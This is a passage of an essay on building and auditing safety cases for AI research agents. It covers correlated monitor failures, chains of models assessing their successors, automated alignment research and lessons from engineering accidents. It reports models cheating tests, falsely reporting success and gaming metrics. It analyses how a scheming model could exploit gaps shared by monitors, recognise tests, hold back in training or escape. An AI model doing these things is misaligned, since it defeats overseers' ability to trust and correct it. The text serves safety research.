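If two cooling pumps each fail to start one time in 100 and β is 0.1, common causes disable both pumps with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Separate failures add 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.0011, roughly eleven times the 0.0001 expected if the pumps failed independently. A third pump of the same kind would leave the risk at about 0.001, because the common causes would disable it too. In the earlier shared-assumption example, β was 0.5.

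For ordinary hardware, engineers estimate β from failure records or from checklists that cover, for example, whether the components are in separate rooms and whether different people maintain them. Typical values range from about 1% to 10%. Nobody has such records for AI safeguards, and the studies of language models suggest that 10% would be far too low for two monitors built on similar models.

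A company could start by measuring how often its monitors miss the same acts of sabotage. Suppose staff plant 1,000 acts, and each of two monitors misses 100. If the monitors were independent, about 10 acts would get past both. If 60 do, the second monitor has cut the number of missed acts from 100 to 60, and the company should use a combined miss rate of 6% in its safety case instead of 1%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence directly, because models from different vendors often share training data or a base model. It also recommends repeating the measurement whenever a vendor updates a model.

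Such a test needs more attempts to detect rarer joint failures, just as spot checks on the judge need larger samples to detect rarer errors. For 95% confidence that two safeguards fail together less than once in a million attempts, staff would need about three million attempts without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli argued on similar grounds in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that has to be extremely reliable.

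The other limit, which matters more for AI, is that the beta-factor model treats failures as random. That is reasonable for pumps, but a scheming AI would choose when to act. If it worked out which kinds of sabotage both monitors miss, it could use only those, and the 6% would then be a poor guide to the company's chance of catching it. If an AI might be scheming, the company should therefore ask whether there is any gap the AI could find, as well as how large the gap is on average.

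### When a layer counts

Chemical engineers use a stricter approach called layers-of-protection analysis. They start with an event that could lead to an accident and estimate how often it happens. They then multiply by the chance that each protective layer fails when needed. The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, so a layer earns credit only if it meets these conditions:

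- It can stop the accident by itself, in time.
- It doesn't depend on whatever caused the original event.
- It doesn't depend on any other layer that has earned credit.
- Someone can test it and check that it still works.

Suppose a faulty controller overfills a tank about once in ten years. An alarm prompts an operator to act, but this fails one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in 100. The tank should then overflow about once in 10,000 years. But if the alarm uses the same level sensor as the controller, and a bad reading from that sensor causes the overfilling, the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years because only the valve counts as a safeguard. The engineers leave the alarm out of the calculation until it has its own sensor, rather than estimating how correlated it is with the controller.

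This rule suits AI safety because it doesn't require a value for β, which nobody knows. The table applies the rule to the debate plan, where the event is the research agent trying to send staff a false paper. The entries are inferences from the plan.

| Safeguard | Could it stop a false paper by itself? | Is it separate from the cause? | Does it earn credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training | It has already failed if the agent is trying this | No | No |
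| Checker model | Yes, if it judges the paper correctly | No, it is a further-trained version of the same model | No |
| Isolated data centre | No, because papers are allowed out | Yes | Not here, though it may against escape |
| Staff reproduce the result without the agent | Yes, for results they can reproduce | Yes | Yes, if the company tests how often it works |

Only one of the plan's four apparent layers counts as protection against false papers. The checker may still be worth running, since it costs little and could catch some mistakes, but the company shouldn't multiply its risk estimate by the checker's failure rate. That would be justified only if the checker came from a different model and there was evidence that the two seldom make the same mistakes. The same applies to Google DeepMind's second line of defence if its monitoring model is the previous generation of the model it monitors.

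### Two arguments for the same claim

Arguments can back each other up, as safeguards can. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument, in which each leg is a separate line of reasoning for the same claim. One leg might be a long series of tests and another a mathematical proof that the software matches its specification. Rushby points out that people usually want both because they informally hope the methods will fail independently. After experiments like Knight and Leveson's, we should be as sceptical of this hope for arguments as for programs.

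In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) worked out how much confidence a second leg adds to a safety claim. The claim in their model is that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The testing leg could be wrong because the oracle that judges the test results is faulty, and the proof leg could be wrong because the specification is faulty. These doubts are probably related, since someone who misunderstood what the system should do could easily get both the oracle and the specification wrong.

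In one example, each leg alone left a doubt of 0.12. Both together left 0.045, which is much lower but still above the 0.014 that multiplying the two doubts would have given. In another example, testing alone left a doubt of 0.074, the proof alone left 0.12, and both together left 0.062, so adding the proof to the tests barely reduced the doubt.

Littlewood and Wright also found that when the doubts about the oracle and the specification were very highly correlated, a successful proof slightly reduced the confidence that successful tests had produced. This is probably because they cautiously assume that any system will pass a check against a wrong specification, so a pass slightly raises the probability that the specification is wrong. If a wrong specification nearly always comes with a faulty oracle, the proof casts doubt on the tests as well.

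The effect can be much larger, even with only one leg. In an extreme case, found by searching for odd results, an expert starts with 99.6% confidence in the claim, which falls to 66.8% after the system passes 17,921 tests without a failure.

In the example, the expert expected a correctly specified system to fail about once in 2,500 tests, so about seven failures would have been normal. Having seen none, the expert suspects that the oracle is missing failures, and the probability of a faulty oracle rises from under 1% to about 47%. The expert also believes that faulty oracles and wrong specifications often occur together, so the probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.4% to 33%. A system built to the wrong specification would almost certainly fail too often.

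Littlewood and Wright don't take a position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these, but something similar seems quite possible for AI systems that may recognise tests. To use invented numbers, suppose a company is 90% confident that a model is honest. Even an honest model would get through a long set of tests with no suspicious answers only 5% of the time, while a scheming model that recognised the tests would do so 80% of the time. If the model gives no suspicious answers, the company's confidence that it is honest should fall from 90% to 36%. So before adding a second leg, assessors should ask how a perfect result could come about if the claim were false.

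According to Rushby, these oddities disappear from Littlewood and Wright's model when one leg, if it is sound, shows that a property holds without exception. More successful tests then always increase confidence. Software analysis can sometimes provide such a leg, for instance by showing that a program never divides by zero. It might provide one for parts of the data centre's software, but no existing method could provide one for a model's honesty.

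### When doubts offset one another

Doubts about two safety arguments offset one another when the condition that defeats one argument tends to leave the other intact. If the arguments fail independently, the chance that both fail is the product of their individual chances of failure. The chance can be lower than that, or even zero, if they fail in opposite conditions.

Two arguments for the research agent's safety can depend on its capability in opposite ways, so that one wrong estimate of that capability can't defeat both. One argument might be that the agent isn't capable enough to sabotage research without staff noticing, which fails if it turns out to be more capable than expected. Another might be that debate training has made it honest, which fails if it is too weak to find good arguments.

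Even so, somebody has to show that the argument from weakness and the argument from debate together cover every level of capability. Imagine a scale of capability from 0 to 100. If the argument from weakness holds up to 60 and the argument from debate holds from 40 upwards, at least one always holds. But if the argument from weakness holds only up to 40 and the argument from debate only from 60, neither covers an agent at 50, which is capable enough to sabotage research but not capable enough for debate to have made it honest. There may be another gap at the top of the scale, because Dung and Mai expect that debate could stop working once people can no longer follow the arguments.

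When a plan needs both claims, confidence in one can't make up for doubt about the other, but a safety margin sometimes can. If the debate case holds even when a model gives up 3 points of reward, and the exploration team's best estimate is 1 point, the case still holds if that estimate is 2 points too low. This margin protects the plan against measurement error, but not against a model that has learned to fool the test.

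## When each AI system helps to show that its successor is safe

A model that monitors its successor is a doubtful safeguard, because the two may share the same faults. Some plans go further and have the older model do much of the research that people rely on to decide whether its successor is safe. The successor then does the same for the next model.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a simplified version of this plan. Researchers first establish that an AI research agent, Agent 0, isn't scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with people to align and test a more capable Agent 1. The work ends in an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate the probability that Agent 1 isn't scheming. The assessment can be a full safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. If the estimated probability is high enough,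 the company deploys Agent 1, which helps to assess Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence, with people doing less of the work each time. The hope is that each agent can do the research needed to align the next one, provided the next one is only slightly more capable.

A footnote in the paper adds a condition for using Agent 1 to help assess Agent 2. Evaluators must estimate both whether Agent 1 is scheming and whether anyone can judge its research well enough to assess Agent 2 accurately. An agent with no hidden goals would still fail this condition if its work were too hard to check.

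The plan isn't circular, because no agent helps to assess itself or an earlier agent. This also means Agent 0 has to be assessed without help from its successors.

### How the plan can fail without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues focus on the possibility that the assessment looks convincing but is wrong, even though nobody is sabotaging anything. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. Agent 0 could be scheming after all and sabotage the research, or the agents and people might find no way to align the next agent, in which case the company would at least know that it had failed.

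The problem comes from what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear test of success. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise, because people nearly always get it right. Deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a far more capable one is hard to supervise, because people often misjudge such questions in consistent ways.

Alignment research involves many of these decisions. Researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. But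 in alignment, a mistaken safety assessment could lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone found the error.

Some errors occur in individual results. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but an error in the design of an experiment may be harder to notice. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. If agents start to invent their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all the research aimed at improving scores on it.

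People and agents also make errors when they combine results that are individually correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by one agent, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. All ten assume the persona selection model, which is roughly the theory that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to play. Anyone who treats the papers as ten independent pieces of evidence will be overconfident.

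Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before anyone reads the papers there is a 20% chance that the new agent is scheming. Each paper reports a test that the agent is certain to pass if it isn't scheming and has a 50% chance of passing if it is. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory behind the papers is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. After ten passes, the chance of scheming is then about 1 in 40, and a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly lower it.

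Human research has these problems too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors may be harder to find in research by AI:

- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't, and reviewers may not think to look for them.
- Agents share weights, data and training methods, so their results are more closely correlated than those of separate human researchers.
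- An assessment may draw on far more papers, with more hidden connections between them.
- Arguments about superintelligence may depend on ideas that people can't follow.

These are mostly arguments rather than measurements, though the studies of language models' shared mistakes support the third. The first is especially hard to fix because the obvious remedy, more training on human feedback, could make it worse.

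An agent could pick out a few key papers so that people have less to combine, but people would have to trust its choice. Debate doesn't solve the problem either, because its subclaims together imply the main claim, whereas an overall safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways. So even if the debate plan produced an agent that wrote only honest papers, somebody would still need a reliable way to combine them into an overall assessment. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising on cases where the answer is known. For instance, one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with an agent's help.

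### Automation collapse

Researchers at UK AISI made a related argument in 2024, which they called automation collapse. It compares three ways of getting a method for making AI safe:

1. People write the method.
2. AI writes the method, and people check it by running tests that people designed.
3. AI writes the method, and people also check the AI's reasoning and any new kinds of experiment it invents.

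The second way doesn't require anyone to understand the AI's method, but people do have to know that a method that passes the tests is safe. The tests, the agents and the rules for choosing a winner together form a procedure that people designed to produce an AI system they will trust. That procedure is therefore a human-written alignment method and needs the same justification as any other, which makes the second way a version of the first.

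Suppose agents try a thousand training methods and keep the one that scores best on an honesty test. The company might admit that the test is imperfect but say that a thousand attempts aren't enough to exploit its flaws. That could well be true, but it is a new claim about the test that needs support.

The argument is strongest when a test stands in for something nobody can observe, such as how a superintelligence would behave if it had real power. It is weaker when people can check the finished product directly. If an agent writes a formal proof, a simple program can check it, and it doesn't matter how the agent found it. People still have to show that the theorem is the one they need, but this is much easier than justifying the agent's whole research process. Some justification is always needed, but how much depends heavily on what the agents produce.

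Even if this argument is right, automation could still be useful, because a collapsed scheme might make research much faster. The researchers advise a company with a good argument for an automated scheme to ask whether the same argument would support a simpler one that gives agents less freedom. For example, instead of letting an agent design tempting test scenarios however it likes, the company could train one model to rewrite a scenario until another model misbehaves.

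The third way avoids the collapse, but it requires people to judge unfamiliar reasoning. For example, an agent might try thousands of rewordings of a harmless request and find one that makes a model misbehave. People must then decide whether the misbehavior is a sign of bad intentions or a quirk that would almost never matter in practice.

### The more hopeful case

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he points out that the AI doing the research only has to match the best human researchers and doesn't need to be superintelligent. It can then do much more research than they could, much faster.

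Carlsmith distinguishes between judging a piece of work and judging the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because few people could invent such a story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. People can judge the work of AI agents that do research in both ways, by reading their papers and by studying how the agents behave on easier problems with known answers.

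He would begin with empirical research, where experiments can expose mistakes. He would then use it to improve the methods for checking conceptual research, where people mostly have to think and argue. For example, a company could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't work on string theory would then try to reach those results with the model's help, using different methods of oversight. Since the company knows the answers, it can see which methods work.

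This adds the assumption that methods which work where answers are known will also work where they aren't. Carlsmith accepts that making a safety case is partly conceptual work, because somebody has to combine varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk, which is the task Bowkis and colleagues worry about most. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people could do enough of this work to get the first human-level AI researcher without a lot of help from AI. His approach also requires that the agents aren't scheming, that people catch them if they are, or that people can get good research even from schemers, an option he finds frightening.

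Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has argued since 2022 that checking an idea is often easier than coming up with one. An AI could produce a million proposals, and people would only need to recognise the best. This assumes that reviewers very rarely accept bad proposals. If one proposal in a thousand is sound, and reviewers accept all the sound ones and one in a thousand of the rest, about half of the proposals they accept will be flawed, and these will be the flawed proposals that look most sound.

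Leike's newer case, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), relies more on small steps. Over six months in 2025, Anthropic's models did much better in automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Fairly simple changes to training nearly eliminated some kinds of misbehaviour. He expects AI systems that can do research to arrive through a series of similar improvements, so developers can adjust safeguards as they go. He also expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since alignment is their own field. But he admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite aiming much of its 2025 oversight research at them.

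His case assumes that small steps in capability bring only small changes in behaviour. Irving, who co-wrote the Bowkis paper, disagrees. He told his interviewer, Reed, that he expects a "phase shift" when models go from human level to superintelligence, and that the companies have no data from models past that shift. In about 2022 he worked on a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when it answered factual questions. When his team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems.

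Leike suggests making up for poor judgement by having models replicate the most interesting results many times. This assumes the attempts won't all contain the same mistake. Replication should catch accidental errors, but copies of one model may misread an experiment the same way every time. A reader of Leike's post added that fuzzy judgements are everywhere in research, even in choosing what to plot, so people can't simply pick them out and check them. A company could at least have people or an unrelated model repeat a random sample of the work.

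### Experiments with AI researchers

Anthropic has tested some of this. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The copies closed 97% of it in five days, for about $18,000.

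The problem suited the agents because a single number measured success, but they still tried to game it. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. When they tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it made no significant difference. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could become evaluating results instead of having ideas, which is what we would expect from automation collapse.

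Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested something closer to a real step in the chain in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods, which is the kind of restriction the automation collapse argument supports. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best gave the model an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released version of Claude Opus 4.8.

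This result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it concerns ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, that an automated audit can score. Nobody asked Claude Sonnet 5 to estimate whether its successor was scheming, and the improved model didn't then align another one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise.

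AI agents in both studies often produced similar ideas. The nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 quickly settled on a few ideas unless the researchers gave each a different starting point. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, where agents worked on smaller models, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach. Different starting points can lead agents to try different methods, but that doesn't show they will notice different mistakes. The audits in those main experiments also used one Claude model as both questioner and judge, so a blind spot common to Claude models could affect both the fixes and the grades.

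### Oversight passed up a series of models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely a whole chain is to work. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from getting past it. They gave each model an Elo score for each role, using the rating system from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead of an opponent should win about ten games for every one it loses. They then compared these scores with the model's general Elo score, which is based on how people rate its answers in ordinary use.

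They then imagined a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. The chain works only if the overseer wins at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The last column of the table gives this chance when the final model is 400 general Elo points above the first overseer and the chain has the best number of steps.

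| Game | Overseer's job | Who gains more from general ability? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers identify a hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the debater who is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden bad behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7%, but that is not very encouraging because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. The chances of success fall further as the gap grows. These figures aren't forecasts for real AI companies, because the games were simple and the models were only pretending to be deceptive. Engels and colleagues also tested only single steps, then calculated the results for several steps by assuming that one step doesn't affect another.

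The more useful lesson is about the size of the steps. Suppose overseers have a 400-point advantage in some game when both players have the same general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The final model is 800 points above the first overseer. The formula that Engels and colleagues use then gives these results:

| Number of steps | Chance that each step works | Chance that the whole chain works |
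|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Smaller steps are easier to oversee, but there are more of them, and beyond a certain point the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit. Someone who argues for small steps therefore needs to show that making the steps smaller reduces the risk of each one enough to offset their larger number.

### Ten steps at 98%

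Each round of the Bowkis plan requires showing that the new agent isn't scheming and that people can judge its research. If each claim has a 99% chance of being true, given that everything before it went well, a round has about a 98% chance of success. The chances multiply, so ten rounds have about an 82% chance of all succeeding, twenty have about 67%, and 35 have just under 50%. A company that wants 95% confidence in all ten rounds needs about 99.5% confidence in each round.

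The true figure could be higher if the same doubts apply to more than one round. In the extreme case, the whole 2% doubt is about one theory that every round uses, so the chance stays at 98% however many rounds there are. But this is true only if the 98% properly accounts for the chance that the theory is wrong. A company that had counted the ten papers as independent would have started with a figure that was too high.

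The true figure could also be lower, since each agent is harder to assess than the last. If reliability starts at 98% and drops by one percentage point each round, the chance of passing all ten rounds is about 51%. If nine rounds each have a 98% chance of success and the one that passes human level has only a 50% chance, the overall chance is about 42%. If Irving is right about a phase shift, success in the early rounds is weak evidence of success in that round.

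A failed round is also hard to recover from. If Agent 3 is scheming, it will be helping to assess Agent 4, so nobody can count on later rounds to correct the failure. If Agent 3 only makes mistakes that people don't notice, a more capable successor might find them, but it might also have learned to make them.

Repairs within a round can help. One plan on Anthropic's alignment blog is to audit a model at several points in its training. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, developers look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. How much this helps depends on how often an attempt produces a good model. Suppose the audit passes every good model and catches 90% of bad ones. If 80% of attempts produce a good model, only about 2% of the models that eventually pass will be bad. If only 20% of attempts do, about 29% of those that pass will be bad. The plan does require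 developers to change course if they keep failing in the same way. They should also record how many attempts each model took, because a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

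## Auditing the whole argument and keeping it current

Each agent in such a chain is a new system, so a guarantee that held for one agent may not hold for the next. Investigators have traced three well-known accidents in older industries to engineers carrying guarantees over to new systems without rechecking them.

### Three guarantees that nobody rechecked

The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because of a software function it didn't need. The function aligned the guidance units before launch, then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let staff restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently, but its engineers kept the feature so that it could share software with the earlier rockets.

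According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had found seven variables that might grow too large for their number format. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. For the variable that depended on sideways speed, this was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up sideways speed five times as fast. Project partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the assumption and to leaving Ariane 5's flight path out of the specification for the guidance units. The code contained no reference to the reasons for the decision, and the volume of project documents obscured the assumption from outside reviewers.

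A ground test that fed simulated Ariane 5 flight data into a guidance unit would have exposed the fault. The project team had planned to include the real units in its full flight simulations but dropped the idea in 1992, partly because the units had to pass separate tests. After the accident, engineers reproduced the failure in a simulation using the actual flight data.

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six people between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some and seriously injuring others. No official body investigated, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, so the standard account is Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993). The manufacturer, AECL, assumed that software could keep the machine safe without some of the hardware interlocks used in earlier models.

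AECL also reused software from those models. Leveson reports in *Safeware* that AECL's quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that the new machine contained some routines from the Therac-20. A bug related to one of the accidents later turned up in the Therac-20, where hardware interlocks had kept it from hurting anyone. The Therac-20's good record therefore reflected the software and the interlocks together, and was weak evidence about the software alone. AECL's first risk assessment left the software out. If AECL had included it and checked which errors the old interlocks had been catching, it would have had a good chance of finding the problem. An AI company would repeat the mistake if it cited a model's clean record under close monitoring as a reason to remove the monitoring.

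The third accident involved a real safety case. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

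Haddon-Cave found that the people who worked on the Nimrod's safety case widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But engineers had changed the aircraft during that time, adding another hot duct in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. The most likely source of the fuel that caught fire was an overflow during refuelling.

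Three organisations relied on the assumption. BAE Systems, which did the first two phases of the safety case, left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, then gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. One of the open hazards was H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, which the Ministry of Defence's project team later rated "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of its reports. Anyone who had read them and followed H73 to its evidence would have found that nobody had properly assessed it.

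### An audit in five steps

An auditor can look for these mistakes by taking each borrowed claim through the same steps:

1. Trace the claim to its evidence.
2. Confirm that the conditions under which the evidence was collected match the present use.
3. Look for what would defeat the claim.
4. Name an owner.
5. Set the event that will reopen the question.

This order saves work because the auditor doesn't need to compare the evidence's conditions with anything if the evidence doesn't exist. The audit of the debate plan's exploration guarantee stops at the first step. The proof for prover-estimator debate passes that step because the auditor can find a corrected version, but at the second step the auditor has to ask whether the arguments in real AI research are stable. An audit of H73 would also have stopped at the first step, even though H73 had a number and a place in the hazard list.

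For the first step, some reviewers take the argument apart and examine one inference at a time. Using a method called iTest, they ask whether each inference is properly stated, whether its premises are acceptable, whether its reasoning is acceptable, and whether the premises and reasoning together justify accepting the conclusion. This is slower than reading a safety case from start to finish, but someone who reads straight through can easily accept a weak step because the surrounding text is good.

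The second step is to compare the supplier's contract, if there is one, with the present system. The Ariane board wanted engineers to go further and search the code and its supporting documents for undeclared assumptions, and it wanted suppliers to state all restrictions on the use of their equipment. The guidance unit's specification hadn't mentioned the limit on sideways speed, so an engineer who compared the specification with Ariane 5's flight path might still have found no conflict.

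### Looking for what would defeat a claim

In eliminative argumentation, the author of a safety case lists reasons why a claim might be false and tries to eliminate each one. Goodenough and colleagues proposed reporting the result as x|y, where y is the number of defeaters in the argument and x is the number resolved. This is a count and not a probability, as Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) explain in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it may be about security or reliability instead.)

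Suppose the safety case for a research agent scores 19|20. The case may be sound if the unresolved defeater is a minor doubt about record-keeping, but it has failed if the defeater is that the agent held back in training. The score is the same either way. Now suppose reviewers find five more defeaters that are still unresolved. The score drops to 19|25, even though the agent hasn't changed and the company knows more about it. A company that wants a good score therefore has a reason to stop looking for defeaters. It could also reword ordinary claims as defeaters and resolve them, which would raise both numbers without making anyone safer.

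Assurance 2.0 requires someone to explicitly accept any unresolved defeaters before the safety case is complete. An auditor can then read the remaining doubts and see who accepted them, which is much more useful than a count.

Researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should make us more confident than we were before anyone raised it. Some think it only returns the argument to its earlier state, while others think we should trust a claim somewhat more once it has survived a challenge. The answer probably depends on who raised the challenge, since an author can always invent a weak objection and refute it. Some extra trust is justified if the claim survives a month of attack by a hostile expert.

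It is also unclear when to stop looking for defeaters. A partial solution, borrowed from software testing, is to plant some. Suppose staff hide ten errors in a safety case, and reviewers find four of them along with six genuine errors. If the genuine errors are as hard to find as the planted ones, the reviewers have found about 40% of them, so there are about 15 in total and nine remain. This estimate is rough, and it will be too low if the genuine errors are subtler. But a reviewer who finds none of the planted errors has probably not read the document. Such a test might have shown the Ministry of Defence that QinetiQ had not read the safety case it was reviewing.

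### Owners and reopening events

Joint agreement on an assumption can leave nobody responsible for it. All the main partners had accepted the Ariane assumption, and the inquiry board later asked for clear authority and responsibility among them. In safety engineering, a risk owner decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. When one organisation relies on another's guarantee, the risk owner should be a named person in the organisation relying on it, with the power to stop using the system, though the supplier can still be responsible for the evidence.

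The owner then needs to know when to review the argument again. Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes several kinds of event that can undermine an argument, including a new regulation, a design change, a decision to keep a system in service longer, and operating data that contradict an estimate.

A change in people's behaviour is harder to notice. UK trains have a buzzer that warns the driver of danger. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking, and an argument that relies on their response no longer holds, even though the train hasn't changed. Similarly, staff who review an AI agent's papers may stop reading closely after approving several hundred good ones. The company could set a reopening event for this, such as staff approving papers faster than anyone could read them.

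UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, makes this kind of monitoring part of the safety case. It requires developers to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that each have a threshold and are tied to a particular claim. Developers keep taking these measurements once the vehicles are on the road. A measurement that crosses its threshold is evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. For the claim that a car reliably detects pedestrians, an indicator might count how often the car briefly loses track of one.

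Suppose the safety case for an AI agent that writes papers says that at most one paper in 1,000 contains a serious false statement. If staff check 2,000 papers and catch every such statement, they should find at most two on average. They would have less than a 2% chance of finding six or more if the claim were true, so six is a reasonable threshold for reopening the case. If staff catch only half of the false statements, they should find at most one on average, and finding four or more would be about as unlikely. Someone therefore has to estimate how many errors staff miss before setting the threshold.

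Indicators like these suit claims about mistakes that eventually come to light. They would do little for the exploration guarantee, because a model that is holding back leaves staff nothing to count. That claim needs visible events that trigger its reopening, like those in its sample contract.

### Following a change through the argument

Once something has changed, the auditor has to find everything that depended on it. Kelly and McDermid's procedure has five steps, two of which establish the damage after someone has recognised the change, and two of which repair it:

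1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Mark the piece of evidence, context or requirement that it affects.
3. Follow the links in the diagram to find every claim that may be damaged.
4. Decide how to recover, by weakening a requirement, narrowing the context or finding more evidence.
5. Repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards.

Which parts of the argument an error threatens depends on where it starts. A faulty test result threatens the claim it supports and every claim above that one. A false statement of context also threatens everything beneath it. The procedure deliberately marks more items than the change affects. Engineers then decide which items are affected, and Kelly and McDermid advise them to record their reasons whenever they decide that an item is not.

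The worked example is a nuclear reactor's control system that must respond within five seconds. An analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the claim that the system is fast enough, with 2.6 seconds to spare, so the flaw may not affect the claims that depend on it. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, but the best repair is probably to fix the tool and run the analysis again. If the new worst case is 2.9 seconds, they must restate the claim that cited 2.7. They must also preserve the analysis's assumption about how long each instruction takes.

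An AI company could use the same procedure when it replaces a model. Suppose researchers have trained a probe to read the internal activity of version 1 of a research agent and detect when it is lying. In tests it missed 2% of lies. Several parts of the safety case use this result, and the company now wants to deploy version 2. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

The auditor crosses out the test result, because nobody has tested the probe on version 2. The auditor also crosses out the context statement "the agent is version 1". That statement is near the top of the argument, so nearly every claim beneath it needs review. Researchers then test the probe on version 2 and find that it misses 4% of lies.

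| Claim | How it used version 1 | Decision for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring catches most false papers | Needs the probe to miss no more than 5% of lies | Still supported, with a smaller margin |
| The agent isn't holding back in training | Staff asked the agent about this and used the probe to check its answers; needs no more than 3% | No longer supported |
| The judge model is honest | Researchers ran the probe on the judge, a copy of version 1 | No effect, because the judge hasn't changed; reopen if it does |
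| The agent can't escape from the data centre | Version 1 tried to break out and failed | Reopen; version 2 may be better at it |
| Few published papers contain errors | Staff used the probe to choose which papers to check | Reopen; the sample may miss more errors |

Because the second claim fails, the company can't conclude that training found the honest strategy, so it can't support the top claim that the agent is honest enough to use. Researchers could retrain the probe on version 2 and hope to get below 3%. But monitoring uses the same probe, so they would have to test the retrained probe for monitoring too. Until the repair is complete, the company could keep using version 1 if that version's guarantees still hold.

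An auditor who checked only the claims that use the probe would miss the claim about escape. Someone could easily mark that claim "no effect" by mistake, since the data centre's security hasn't changed. Writing down the reason makes the mistake easier to catch, because a second reader can ask who carried out the test.

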